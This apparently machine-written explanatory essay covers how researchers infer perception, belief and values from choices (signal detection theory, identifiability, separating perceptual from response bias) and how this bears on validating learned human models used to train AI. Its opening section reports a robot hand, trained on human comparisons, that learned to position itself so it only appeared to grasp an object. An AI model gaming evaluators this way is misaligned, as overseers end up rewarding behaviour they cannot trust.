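# Inferring human beliefs and perception from choices, and using them to check learned models of people

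## Inferring what a person sees and believes from what they choose

Several fields have developed methods for inferring what a person saw, believed and wanted from their choices, which are easier to record. Psychophysics, which dates from Gustav Fechner's work of 1860, relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. Decision theory relates choices to beliefs and values. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. These methods now have a further use, because developers build statistical models of people when they train AI systems on human judgements.

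### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm, developed with DeepMind, that learned tasks from people's comparisons of short video clips. In one simulated task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it "only appeared to be grasping it". According to Lang and Forré's *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the evaluators sometimes believed that the hand was grasping the object when it was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour.

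If we know only that an evaluator preferred the clip with the misplaced hand, the cause could be what they perceived, what they believed, what they valued, or how they selected a response. The flat image may have given no usable sense of depth, so the hand looked as if it was around the ball. The evaluator may have noticed that the picture was ambiguous but assumed that a hand so close to a ball is usually holding it. They may have seen the miss clearly and thought that a near miss deserved some credit. Or they may have been tired after several hundred clips and pressed a key without much thought.

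The approvals alone fit all four accounts, but the fix helps to distinguish them. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and reports that this dealt with the problem. The lines changed what evaluators could see but not their values or habits, so the fix's success suggests that the approvals came from how evaluators perceived the scene, or from beliefs based on that perception.

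This division of a choice closely follows one that perception researchers use. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) splits a perceptual decision into a likelihood (how probable the person's internal evidence is under each possible state of the world), a prior, a cost function and a decision rule. An ideal decision-maker multiplies likelihood, prior and cost for each possible state, adds up the results for each available action, and takes the action with the lowest total. Real people depart from this ideal, and the departures are hard to trace to a particular component. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people each completed four sessions of judging whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the answers leaned significantly to one side. People may have fallen back on a favourite answer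 when unsure, which would be a fault in the decision rule, but the same lean could arise if one tilt produced noisier internal evidence than the other, in which case an ideal decision-maker would lean too.

The robot hand was a toy case, but AI developers now depend more on human judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight of AI systems still ultimately depends on people, whose errors under time pressure can reward behaviour that "looks good" without being good. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage of training AI systems to behave as people want, from curating data to auditing the finished system. They call the cognitive properties of those judgements "strikingly under-examined".

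### Some basic terms

Choice data record which option people picked in which situation. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected such data for the algorithm behind the robot hand in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, taking three to five seconds over an average pair.

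A psychometric function is the curve that gives the probability of a response at each level of a stimulus. Suppose an evaluator watches clips in which the gap between hand and ball varies, and answers "not touching" for 10% of the clips with a one-centimetre gap, 50% at three centimetres, 75% at four and nearly all at eight. The threshold is the stimulus level at which responses reach a chosen rate, so at a rate of 75% this evaluator's threshold is four centimetres. Conventions differ, and *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* puts the threshold at the curve's inflection point. It also fits lapse rates, which allow for errors that persist however strong the stimulus is.

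A prior is the set of probabilities that a person brings to a judgement before seeing the current evidence, and a degree of belief is the probability the person assigns to a claim. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments that separate the two. The experimenter picks one of two bingo cages by a random procedure, for instance cage A if a die shows 1 or 2, which sets the prior for A at one third. Subjects then see balls drawn from the hidden cage, each returned before the next draw. If A holds two red balls for every blue one, B holds equal numbers, and six draws give four reds and two blues, the sample matches A's proportions and is about 1.4 times as probable under A as under B. But the prior favours B by two to one, so Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives A a probability of only about 41%. A subject who reasons this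 way will choose B. An observer who sees the choice and assumes that the subject picks the likelier cage can infer that the subject's degree of belief in A is below one half, but not whether it is 41% or 4%.

A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. An evaluator who minds approving a failed grasp three times as much as rejecting a successful one might have utilities of −3 and −1 for these mistakes, and 0 for a correct verdict. This evaluator should approve a clip only when at least 75% sure that the hand holds the ball. If the evaluator and a colleague who minds both mistakes equally are each 70% sure, the evaluator will reject the clip and the colleague will approve it.

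### Why more data may not help

People with different beliefs can also make the same choices. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* explains that the best threshold between two answers depends on the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of payoffs. For example, two evaluators, Ana and Ben, might see equally well and each use the threshold that is best for them.

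| | Prior odds, grasp to miss | Cost of rejecting a real grasp, relative to approving a miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Ana expects real grasps to be twice as common as misses. Ben expects them equally often but is more reluctant to reject a real grasp than to approve a miss. Both approve a clip unless the visual evidence favours a miss by more than two to one, so their approval rates are equal for every clip. If that rate is 70% for some clip, a particular run of seven approvals and three rejections has a probability of about 0.0022 for both Ana and Ben. Ten thousand viewings would be enough to estimate the approval rate to within about a percentage point, but they still wouldn't show whether the viewer has Ana's expectations or Ben's reluctance.

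Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same choices in the situations observed. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, together with stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. In the example, the product is identifiable, but the prior and the cost ratio separately are not. Fixing them requires a different kind of data, not more of the same. Credibly telling both evaluators that half of the clips show misses would help, because Ana would become stricter and Ben would carry on as before.

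The same problem arises in the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of options on which anonymous annotators split 50/50. Every annotator may be wavering, the annotators may form two camps with firm, opposite preferences, or nobody may have a preference but each must pick an option. They prove that any test on such data errs at least half the time in at least one of these cases, even on the favourable assumption that people without a preference choose each option equally often.

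Richer data separate the cases. If the same annotators answer twice, members of the two camps give the same answer both times, while waverers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. An option to abstain then identifies the people with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory, so the support for them comes mainly from the proofs. Their results imply that a developer who averages the disagreement away, or who tailors the system to each camp, is relying on information that anonymous forced choices cannot supply.

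The ambiguity is greater when inferring values and rationality. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows exactly how a person acts in every situation, and so has nothing left to learn from watching. Even then, the behaviour fits a person who pursues a set of goals competently just as well as a person with exactly the opposite goals who reliably picks the worst available means. They argue that preferring simpler explanations does not settle which account is right, because the two are about equally simple. To rule out the perverse account, the observer needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals, which the behaviour itself cannot supply.

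When two explanations fit a person's choices equally well, other measurements can sometimes tell them apart. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) describes two models of choice between gambles that fit standard data equally well. Behavioural economists distinguish them by how long people take to answer. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), brain recordings can distinguish two explanations that predict the same choices if the explanations imply different distributions of the quantities that the recordings track. The same paper says that neither choices nor recordings determine what should count as good for the person.

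### Asking people what they believe

Asking people what they see or believe yields another response, which also depends on their perception, beliefs, values and answering habits. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* (Mihali, Broeker and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the answer can depend on the question. Participants, 22 in each of two experiments, watched a spiral rotate counterclockwise, which makes a spiral shown afterwards seem to turn more clockwise than it does. In some blocks they reported the direction they saw, and in others the direction they believed the second spiral was really moving. They knew about the illusion and got no feedback. Although the stimuli were identical, "see" answers followed the illusion, while "believe" answers corrected for it and, in the second experiment, tended to overcorrect.

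Even the corrected answers are ambiguous. A participant might work out the true direction by allowing for the illusion, or might simply lean towards saying "counterclockwise" after noticing that the other answer comes too easily. The psychometric function shifts in both cases, so Mihali and colleagues also collected confidence ratings. Confidence should shift along with the choices if people allow for the illusion in their reasoning, but not if they merely lean towards one answer. Confidence, reaction times and pupil size all supported the reasoning account. Although the question asked directly for the participant's belief, interpreting the answers required these three further measurements and a model linking each of them to belief.

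Reports have consequences too, and these can affect what people say. Rahnev and Denison suggest that some people in detection experiments would rather miss a faint stimulus than claim to see one that is absent, since a false claim can look like lying. Experimenters can pay for accurate reports, as in some of the bingo-cage studies, where subjects stated a probability instead of naming a cage. The payment scheme rewards honesty, but as Mu and colleagues note, it also gives subjects a harder problem than choosing a cage. Lang and Forré point out that people may not have enough access to their own values to state them as numbers.

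### Two claims about a learned human model

A learned human model is a statistical or neural model, fitted to data, that predicts or represents how a person judges and chooses. Christiano and colleagues trained one. Their neural network gives each moment of a clip a predicted reward, and the model turns the totals for two clips into a probability of choice:

P(prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

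Here R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards. If clip 1 leads by one unit, the formula gives 73%. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which lowers the figure to 71% and caps it at 95% however large the lead. The model makes no other allowance for how people select responses, so everything systematic in their choices goes into the reward. If evaluators regularly mistake a hand in front of the ball for a grasp, the fitted model assigns a high value to hands in front of balls. It may predict the next approval very well, but it is wrong about what the evaluators want. Lang and Forré propose modeling what evaluators believe they saw and attributing the feedback to those beliefs.

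So we can make two different claims about a learned human model. The first is that it predicts the person's choices. The second is that the quantities it labels as values and beliefs match what the person values and believes. A model that describes Ben with Ana's numbers passes every test of the first claim on the clips described above, even though those numbers don't match Ben's values and beliefs. The mismatch shows up when Ben is told that half the clips show misses, because the model predicts that he will become stricter and his choices don't change.

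Cognitive scientists disagree about whether Centaur, a large language model that predicts human choices, is also a model of cognition. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Binz and colleagues, describes how it was trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) accept that Centaur predicts better than models built for single tasks, but deny that this makes it a model of cognition. They argue that it could just as well learn patterns no human shows, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) add that close agreement with human responses is unsurprising in a system trained to produce it, and that many different internal organisations can produce the same responses. Centaur's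 predictions could still be accurate if both objections are right, and accurate predictions may be enough to forecast what evaluators will approve under conditions like those in the training data. Correcting the evaluators' mistakes also requires knowing whether an approval came from a false belief or a real preference.

How much of what a person perceives, believes and values can researchers recover from choices, and under which assumptions? When they do recover something, such as a threshold or a prior, can it validate only the forecasts of a learned human model, or also the quantities inside it? An independently measured prior could show that a model has confused Ana with Ben, but only if researchers measured it without assuming how the two evaluators weigh their mistakes.

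## Measuring sensitivity and separating perceptual bias from response bias

An evaluator's approval rate depends on how well they can tell a grasp from a miss and on how readily they approve. Signal detection theory separates the two by comparing a person's answers to real grasps with their answers to misses. But it doesn't show whether someone approves readily because the clips look like grasps to them or because they lean towards that answer. Telling those apart takes further experiments, each with its own assumptions.

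### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an evaluator watches 100 clips of real grasps and 100 clips of misses, and approves 80 of the grasps and 30 of the misses. An approved grasp is a hit, and an approved miss is a false alarm. In signal detection theory, each clip gives the evaluator some amount of internal evidence for a grasp, and the evaluator approves whenever that evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. The evidence varies between viewings because of noise, so a miss occasionally gives stronger evidence than a real grasp. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that simple versions of the theory treat the evidence from each kind of stimulus as a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same spread for both.

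Under those assumptions, the two rates fix two quantities. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the averages. *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception with opposing directions* gives the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

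c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, because half of the curve lies below its average. Here z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about −0.16. The negative c means the evaluator approves on slightly weaker evidence than the midpoint.

This evaluator is right 75% of the time. If they became much stricter, moving the criterion up to 1, they would approve about 38% of the grasps and 5% of the misses, and their accuracy would fall to 66%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the evaluator's eyesight had got worse, but d′ would still be 1.37.

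The formula assumes that evidence is equally variable for real grasps and misses. If real grasps gave more variable evidence, the formula would return a different d′ each time the evaluator became stricter or more lenient. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't reveal this problem, but researchers can check for it by measuring both rates at several criteria, for instance by changing the payoffs.

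The estimates are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. With 100 clips of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from about 1.0 to 1.7, and for c from −0.35 to 0.03. So these 200 judgements show that the evaluator can tell grasps from misses, but don't establish that the evaluator leans towards approving. With only 20 clips of each kind, the interval for d′ would run from about 0.5 to 2.2.

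### Choosing between two stimuli

In a two-alternative forced choice, the evaluator sees a grasp and a miss, together or one after the other, and is asked to pick the grasp. They don't need a criterion for how much evidence is enough, so a general reluctance to approve has no effect. If they pick whichever clip gives the stronger evidence, they are right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 1.37 gives 83% correct.

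A preference for the left-hand or first clip still affects the answers. Experimenters usually randomise the positions so that this preference doesn't favour either kind of clip, but it still lowers accuracy. Forced choice also hides any perceptual bias that affects both stimuli equally. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) gives the example of two striped patterns, one vertical and one tilted slightly clockwise. Someone to whom everything looks rotated clockwise will pick the more clockwise pattern as accurately as anyone else, because the bias adds the same rotation to both. The task measures how finely they can tell orientations apart, but not which orientation looks vertical to them.

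Many researchers also use the name "two-alternative forced choice" for tasks in which people see one stimulus and choose between two answers, such as "left" and "right". Those tasks do not prevent a person's criterion from affecting their answers.

A single threshold is not enough for stimuli that vary in several dimensions. Colours vary in up to three, and a person may notice a tiny change in one direction but need a much larger one in another. Greengard, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models*, describe the internal noise by a covariance matrix, which gives its size and shape in every direction and can differ from colour to colour. The threshold then becomes a surface around each reference colour. They study the triangle test, in which people pick the odd one out of three stimuli, and the duo-trio test, in which people say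 which of two stimuli matches a reference. If the two colours have the same noise, success in the duo-trio test depends on a single number:

r = (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average internal representations of the two colours, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The number r is the squared distance between the colours in units of noise, and in one dimension it equals d′ squared.

These models have been slow to fit because the probabilities generally have no simple formula in more than one dimension. Greengard and colleagues fitted a model of colour discrimination in 0.30 seconds with an error of 0.8%, while random simulation took 44 minutes and gave an error of 2.9%. They also prove that moving both average representations by the same amount leaves the success probabilities unchanged. So these tests, like forced choice, cannot detect a uniform shift in how all colours look.

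### Lapses and short experiments

Researchers find out which orientation looks vertical to someone by showing one striped pattern at a time, asking whether it tilts to the right or left of vertical, and plotting the answers against the tilt. Suppose the person's internal noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Without bias, they answer "right" to a tilt of s degrees with probability Φ(s/2), which reaches 75% at 1.35 degrees.

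Now suppose that on 10% of trials they blink and press a key at random. Their curve runs from 5% to 95% instead of from 0% to 100%, and it reaches 75% only at 1.53 degrees. The 90% threshold moves further, from 2.56 to 3.19 degrees, although the person sees as well as before. Fitting a curve that doesn't allow for lapses distorts the result further. Under such a curve, the probability of a wrong answer at 8 degrees is about one in 30,000, so a single slip of the finger there makes the best-fitting curve much flatter. And if all the lapses go to the "right" key, the midpoint of the curve moves by 0.28 degrees, which looks like a small bias. Linares and colleagues found that allowing for lapses improved the fit in 14 of 34 sets of data. In models where they didn't fit the lapse rate, they set it to 1% because this worked better than assuming no lapses.

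Short experiments add random error. If the person sees a tilt of 1.35 degrees only 20 times, the standard error of their response rate is about 10 percentage points. On this curve, that corresponds to 0.6 degrees, almost half the threshold.

Parameter recovery shows whether an experiment is long enough to estimate the quantities researchers want from it. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, applied it to a task in which 59 people each judged 300 times which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. Their model has three parameters. The sensory noise σ blurs the contrast difference, and the sensory bias η adds a constant to it. The action noise τ is the probability that someone presses the opposite key from the one they decided on, so key presses are random when τ is 0.5.

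The researchers simulated people with many combinations of these values, 300 trials each, and fitted the model to the simulated choices. Without action noise, the fits recovered σ and η well, though they were slightly off when σ exceeded 0.7 (on a scale where the largest contrast difference is 1). As τ approached 0.5, the estimates stopped tracking the true values. Model recovery failed at a lower τ. Above about 0.35, the comparison favoured a model of pure guessing, even though the simulated people could see the difference in contrast. When σ was above 0.5, the comparison also tended to favour a model without bias when the true bias was as small as 0.125. Part of the difficulty is that sensory noise and action noise both flatten the psychometric function, so the curves look much alike when there is a lot of either.

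The real participants were mostly in the range where recovery works. Their estimated τ lay between 0 and 0.16, and all but one had an estimated σ between 0.1 and 0.6. The model with a bias best described 30 participants, the model without a bias 28, and the guessing model one. However, most of the biases found were between 0.1 and 0.2, close to the size that went undetected in the noisier simulations. Some of the 28 may have a bias that 300 trials were too few to detect.

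Good parameter recovery doesn't show that η measures sensory bias rather than response bias. Ostwald and colleagues fix the decision cutoff at zero, so if a participant sees accurately but prefers the "right" key, that preference will appear as a sensory bias in the fitted model. The simulations can't reveal this mistake because the simulated participants also have a cutoff of zero.

### Why one curve can't separate the two biases

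The problem is general, and a short derivation shows why. Let s be the true tilt of a pattern in degrees, positive to the right. To the person it appears tilted by s + b, where b is their perceptual bias, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. They answer "right" when the apparent tilt exceeds their criterion k. This happens when the noise is greater than k − s − b, so

P(right) = Φ((s + b − k) / σ)

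The steepness of the curve determines σ. The midpoint, where both answers are equally likely, is at s = k − b. Since b and k appear only as the difference b − k, we can infer only their difference from the choices. For each of the people below, b − k is 3 degrees, so their curves are identical if their noise is also the same.

| Perceptual bias b | Criterion k | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
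| 3 | 0 | Patterns look 3 degrees too far to the right, and they report what they see |
| 0 | −3 | They see accurately, but answer "right" unless the pattern looks at least 3 degrees to the left |
| 2 | −1 | Patterns look 2 degrees too far to the right, and they also lean towards "right" |
| −1 | −4 | Patterns look too far to the left, but a strong lean towards "right" outweighs this |

As with Ana and Ben, more trials of the same kind would only measure the difference more precisely.

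Signal detection theory doesn't reliably separate perceptual bias from response bias. People often read d′ as the perceptual part of a judgement and the criterion, which measures bias, as the part that comes from the decision. This reading implies that anything that changes the criterion but not d′ has left perception unchanged. Witt, Taylor and colleagues reject that inference in *Signal Detection Measures Cannot Distinguish Perceptual Biases from Response Biases* (2015), because a change in perception can also change the measured bias.

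Suppose, for example, that a new camera angle makes every clip, grasp or miss, look half a standard deviation more like a grasp to the evaluator with 80% hits and 30% false alarms. Hits rise to 91% and false alarms to 49%. d′ stays at 1.37 because both curves move by the same amount, but c falls from −0.16 to −0.66. All of these numbers would be the same if the camera had stayed where it was and the evaluator had lowered their criterion by half a standard deviation. The formula for c measures the cutoff from the midpoint between the two curves, so it can't show whether the cutoff or the curves moved.

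The older reading is still in use. Rowe and van Boxtel (2025), in *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, asked 22 people to identify faint letters, with either vowels or consonants appearing 80% of the time. Without added visual noise, the average criterion was 0.52, meaning that people leaned towards the common category. Moderate noise raised d′ from 1.0 to about 2.1 and lowered the criterion to about 0.3. They conclude that the noise affected decision-making and not perceptual sensitivity. But the noise also changed the image, so the rare letters may have looked different, and measuring the criterion can't rule this out.

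A lower criterion also doesn't necessarily mean that people had become more willing to report rare letters, because a criterion measured in units of noise often changes when sensitivity does. An ideal observer who expects a rare letter on one trial in five reports one only when the evidence favours it by more than four to one. In the units of c, that cutoff is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by d′. It falls from 1.39 to 0.66 when d′ rises from 1.0 to 2.1, even though the observer's expectations and preferences stay the same. This can't be the whole explanation, since the criterion was also low under the heaviest noise, when people were performing at chance.

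The confound also affects how researchers should score answers. At tilts of 2 degrees, a person with a σ of 2 degrees and no bias is correct 84% of the time for both left and right tilts. If the same person saw every pattern as tilted 2 degrees further right than it is, they would be correct about 98% of the time for right tilts and 50% for left tilts. Their average accuracy would fall to 74%, making them look less sensitive than they are. Linares and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the proportion of "right" answers against the signed tilt, instead of marking each answer as correct or incorrect.

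### Changing what each answer means

Linares and colleagues separated b from k by changing which answer goes with which percept. On some trials, participants imagined a reference point above the pattern and said whether the pattern pointed to the right or left of it. On others, they imagined the point below. A line tilted clockwise points right at the top and left at the bottom, so a participant who perceives a clockwise tilt should press the "right" key when the point is above and the "left" key when it is below.

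Suppose we count the answers that correspond to "clockwise" under each instruction. If a pattern looks rotated clockwise, it does so wherever the person imagines the reference, so a perceptual bias shifts both curves the same way. But a person who favours the "right" key will give too many clockwise answers with the reference above and too few with the reference below. In the formula, the criterion k becomes −k:

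Reference above: shift = b − k

Reference below: shift = b + k

If the shifts are 3 degrees and 1 degree, then b is their average, 2 degrees, and k is −1. The person has a perceptual bias of 2 degrees clockwise and a response bias of 1 degree towards the "right" key. A purely perceptual bias would have given shifts of 3 and 3, and a pure preference for the "right" key would have given 3 and −3.

The same trials can test the quantities inside a learned human model. Suppose a model is fitted only to trials with the reference above and attributes the whole shift to perception. It predicts those trials perfectly, but it predicts a shift of 3 degrees with the reference below, when the person's shift there is only 1 degree.

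Of the 32 participants in two experiments, 30 had a significant perceptual bias and 15 had a significant response bias. In the first experiment, the perceptual biases were on average about three times as large as the response biases. The researchers also tested other explanations of the response biases. Adding a tendency to press one key on a few trials regardless of the stimulus did not improve the model's fit for anyone. A model in which people guess when the evidence falls in an uncertain range did worse than one with a shifted criterion in almost every case.

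The calculation has two equations but could have four unknowns, because each instruction could have its own perceptual bias and its own criterion. Solving for b and k therefore requires assuming that the perceptual bias stays the same and the criterion reverses exactly. Suppose the true perceptual bias is 2 degrees, but the person favours the "right" key by 1 degree only when the reference is above. The shifts are then 3 and 2, and the method returns a perceptual bias of 2.5 and a response bias of 0.5. The perceptual bias might also change if imagining the reference in a different place moves the person's attention. In 6 of the 34 data sets from the first experiment, the slopes of the two curves differed, which suggests that the instruction sometimes affected how noisy perception was.

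A person could also favour the answer "clockwise", whichever key stands for it. This preference would not reverse, so the method would count it as a perceptual bias. To check for this, Linares and colleagues asked the same people whether the pattern was aligned with the reference or not, a question that doesn't mention direction. The perceptual biases from the two tasks correlated strongly (r = 0.81), so a preference for "clockwise" can't explain most of the effect.

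That concern would be more serious for people who evaluate AI systems. Ben minds rejecting a real grasp more than approving a miss. If an experimenter asked him to flag misses instead of approving grasps, he would flag few of them, for the same reason that he used to approve many clips. Changing the response mapping removes a habit of favoring one word or key, but Ben's reluctance comes from the consequences of his answer, so it would remain and look like a perceptual bias.

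In *The length of a piece of string*, Devinck, Le Bohec and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the method to an unexpected finding about length. People compared an intact line of 200 pixels with the total length of a line broken into pieces. The broken line had to be much longer to seem equal. It took 278 pixels with five pieces and 352 with ten. People may have found the comparison hard and picked the intact line when unsure. To test this, 19 new participants reported which side was longer on half the trials and which was shorter on the other half. A preference for the intact line would raise the point of equality under the first question and lower it under the second.

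For five pieces, the points of equality were 328.5 pixels when people reported the longer side and 309.0 when they reported the shorter. The same arithmetic as before gives a perceptual effect of about 119 pixels and a response bias of about 10. Devinck and colleagues conclude that a response bias can't explain the effect, mainly because the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap. But the intervals are wide, running from 267.7 to 389.2 and from 261.6 to 356.4, so the data are also consistent with a larger response bias. Both estimates are even less certain because they lie near the end of the tested range, which stopped at 340 pixels.

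Even so, a bias of 10 pixels would be small beside an effect of over 100. The effect also appeared with strips of black card on paper plates, where ten pieces had to total 158 millimetres to match a 100-millimetre strip. Asking both questions can't rule out a poor method of judging, though. Someone who goes by the longest single piece, instead of adding up the pieces, would judge the broken line shorter under both questions, even if they saw every piece accurately. When another group had 2.5 seconds to look around freely, the underestimate for ten pieces was 32%, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Some of the effect may therefore come from how people inspect and add up the pieces in a brief display.

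### Comparing contexts

Researchers can't explain a new response mapping to an animal in words, and the rewards that teach an animal a task also influence its answers. Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts*, study a task in which a monkey judges whether a patch of dots moves left or right while a moving background distorts the apparent direction. If the experimenters reward the true direction, the animal sometimes gets no reward for reporting what it saw. In a simulation, a learning agent shifted its criterion in response, and after about 20 sessions the measured bias had disappeared even though the agent's perceptual bias hadn't changed.

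The researchers instead reward the animal for reporting what it probably saw, which requires estimating its perceptual bias during the session. They randomly mix three backgrounds, two that distort the apparent direction in opposite ways and one that is neutral. They treat each measured shift B as the sum of a perceptual bias P, which depends on the background, and a decision bias D, which doesn't. Suppose the shifts are 30 degrees with one distorting background, 0 with the other and 10 with the neutral one. If the neutral background causes no perceptual bias, D is 10 degrees, and P is 20 degrees for the first distorting background and −10 for the second.

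Plain subtraction doesn't work well with only a few dozen trials, so the method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior for each bias, based on earlier sessions, and after the first 33 trials it updates the estimates with every answer. When Dong and colleagues started without prior information, the estimates fluctuated widely for the first few hundred trials. Narrow priors centred on the wrong values gave steady but wrong estimates.

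One monkey completed more than 50 sessions with the method, and its estimated perceptual biases showed no significant trend. In an earlier study that gave random rewards on ambiguous trials, the same monkey's measured biases had shrunk. The stable estimates are consistent with the idea that the new rewards removed the incentive to compensate for perceptual biases. But the monkey's true biases are unknown, so the method's accuracy could be tested directly only in simulation.

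To separate the two biases, the method assumes that the decision bias is the same for every background. This is plausible when the backgrounds alternate unpredictably and treating them differently would not earn more reward. In the simulations, the method still worked when the decision bias drifted for all backgrounds together, but it failed when the agent learned a separate criterion for each background faster than the estimates could settle. Perception must also be unbiased on the neutral background, because the method would count any perceptual bias there as a decision bias. The method therefore measures how a background changes perception, whereas changing the response mapping can also measure a bias that is always present.

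### Reproducing the stimulus

Another approach is to have people reproduce what they saw instead of choosing between two answers. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, showed 138 people a series of lines, each for half a second. After a short delay, a prompt told them either to say whether the line was shorter or longer than a reference line, or to reproduce its length. They didn't know which task was coming while they looked at the line, so they couldn't look at it differently for each task.

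Each participant experienced one of three manipulations, which pushed answers towards "long" in one half of the experiment and towards "short" in the other. The first was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The second was a payoff scheme that penalized one kind of mistake more than the other. The third changed the base rate, so either long or short lines were more common. The researchers explained the payoffs and base rates in advance and checked that participants understood them.

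All three manipulations changed the choices, but only the illusion changed the reproductions. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two halves of the experiment, measured in standard deviations. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the reproduction data are if there is an effect than if there is none.

| Manipulation | Effect on choices | Effect on reproductions | Bayes factor for reproductions |
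|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | 0.67 | 1.29 | 66,670 |
| Base rates | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Payoffs | 1.08 | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The last two Bayes factors are moderate evidence, about four to one, for no effect. They are just below 0.3, the threshold at which the researchers allowed themselves to stop collecting data. A stronger reason to believe the result is that payoffs and base rates affected the choices more than the illusion did. If payoffs and base rates had done this by changing how long the lines looked, they should have had a large effect on the reproductions too.

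Reproductions are also responses, and people may have habits in making them. Someone who always draws lines a little too long will do so in both halves of the experiment, so this habit cancels out in the comparison, but a habit that changed with the manipulation would not. However, the payoffs penalized wrong choices but not wrong reproductions, so participants had little reason to distort what they drew. The reproductions also followed the true lengths fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.71. In the illusion condition, Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues told participants only their total number of mistakes, because separate totals for "long" and "short" would have let participants correct for the illusion.

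Researchers still need a second task even when they measure response times, because response times don't reliably separate the two kinds of bias. The drift diffusion model treats a decision as noisy evidence that accumulates from a starting point until it reaches one of two boundaries. A person can favour an answer because they start closer to its boundary, which mostly affects fast answers, or because something adds a constant push towards it, which affects fast and slow answers alike. In follow-up experiments with 220 people, the illusion acted mainly through the push, while payoffs and base rates tended to move the starting point. But payoffs and base rates also produced a push, and in one experiment the push from payoffs was larger than the push from the illusion. The parameters differ when researchers compare several manipulations in the same task, but a value from a single condition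 doesn't show whether a bias is perceptual.

The lines in these experiments were clearly visible, and people only had to judge their length. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues leave open whether payoffs and expectations change what people experience when they have to say whether a faint stimulus was present.

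## Whether choices reveal conscious perception

People sometimes tell faint stimuli apart while saying that they see nothing. A stimulus is above a person's objective threshold if they discriminate it better than chance, and above their subjective threshold if they report seeing it. Suppose someone judges the tilt of faint stripes correctly on 65% of several hundred trials, but says every time that the screen looked blank. The stripes are above that person's objective threshold but below their subjective one. This could mean that the person perceives the stripes without awareness, or only that they are cautious about saying "I saw it".

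### Two observers with the same sensitivity

Two hypothetical observers, Clara and David, each have a d′ of 1.5 for telling a faint patch from a blank screen. When asked which of two intervals contained the patch, both are right 86% of the time. When they view one screen at a time and say whether they saw a patch, Clara says "yes" to 77% of the patches and 23% of the blanks, while David says "yes" to 11% of the patches and 0.3% of the blanks. David also reports that in the two-interval task he usually experiences nothing and guesses the interval.

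In signal detection terms, Clara's criterion is 0 and David's is 2. David's answers would be the same under three different explanations. He may have the same faint experiences as Clara but report only the clearest. He may have poorer experiences that he doesn't count as seeing. Or his visual system may guide his choices without producing any experience.

People with ordinary sight can also be cautious about reporting what they saw when something unexpected appears. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, researchers asked people who were busy with another task whether they had noticed anything unusual. The group's d′ was 1.81 and its criterion was 0.31 (a bias toward "no"), which corresponds to "yes" answers from about 72% of the people shown an extra line and 11% of those shown none. As a group, people who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance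 on a question about the line, so they may have been aware of it without reporting it.

### The argument from blindsight

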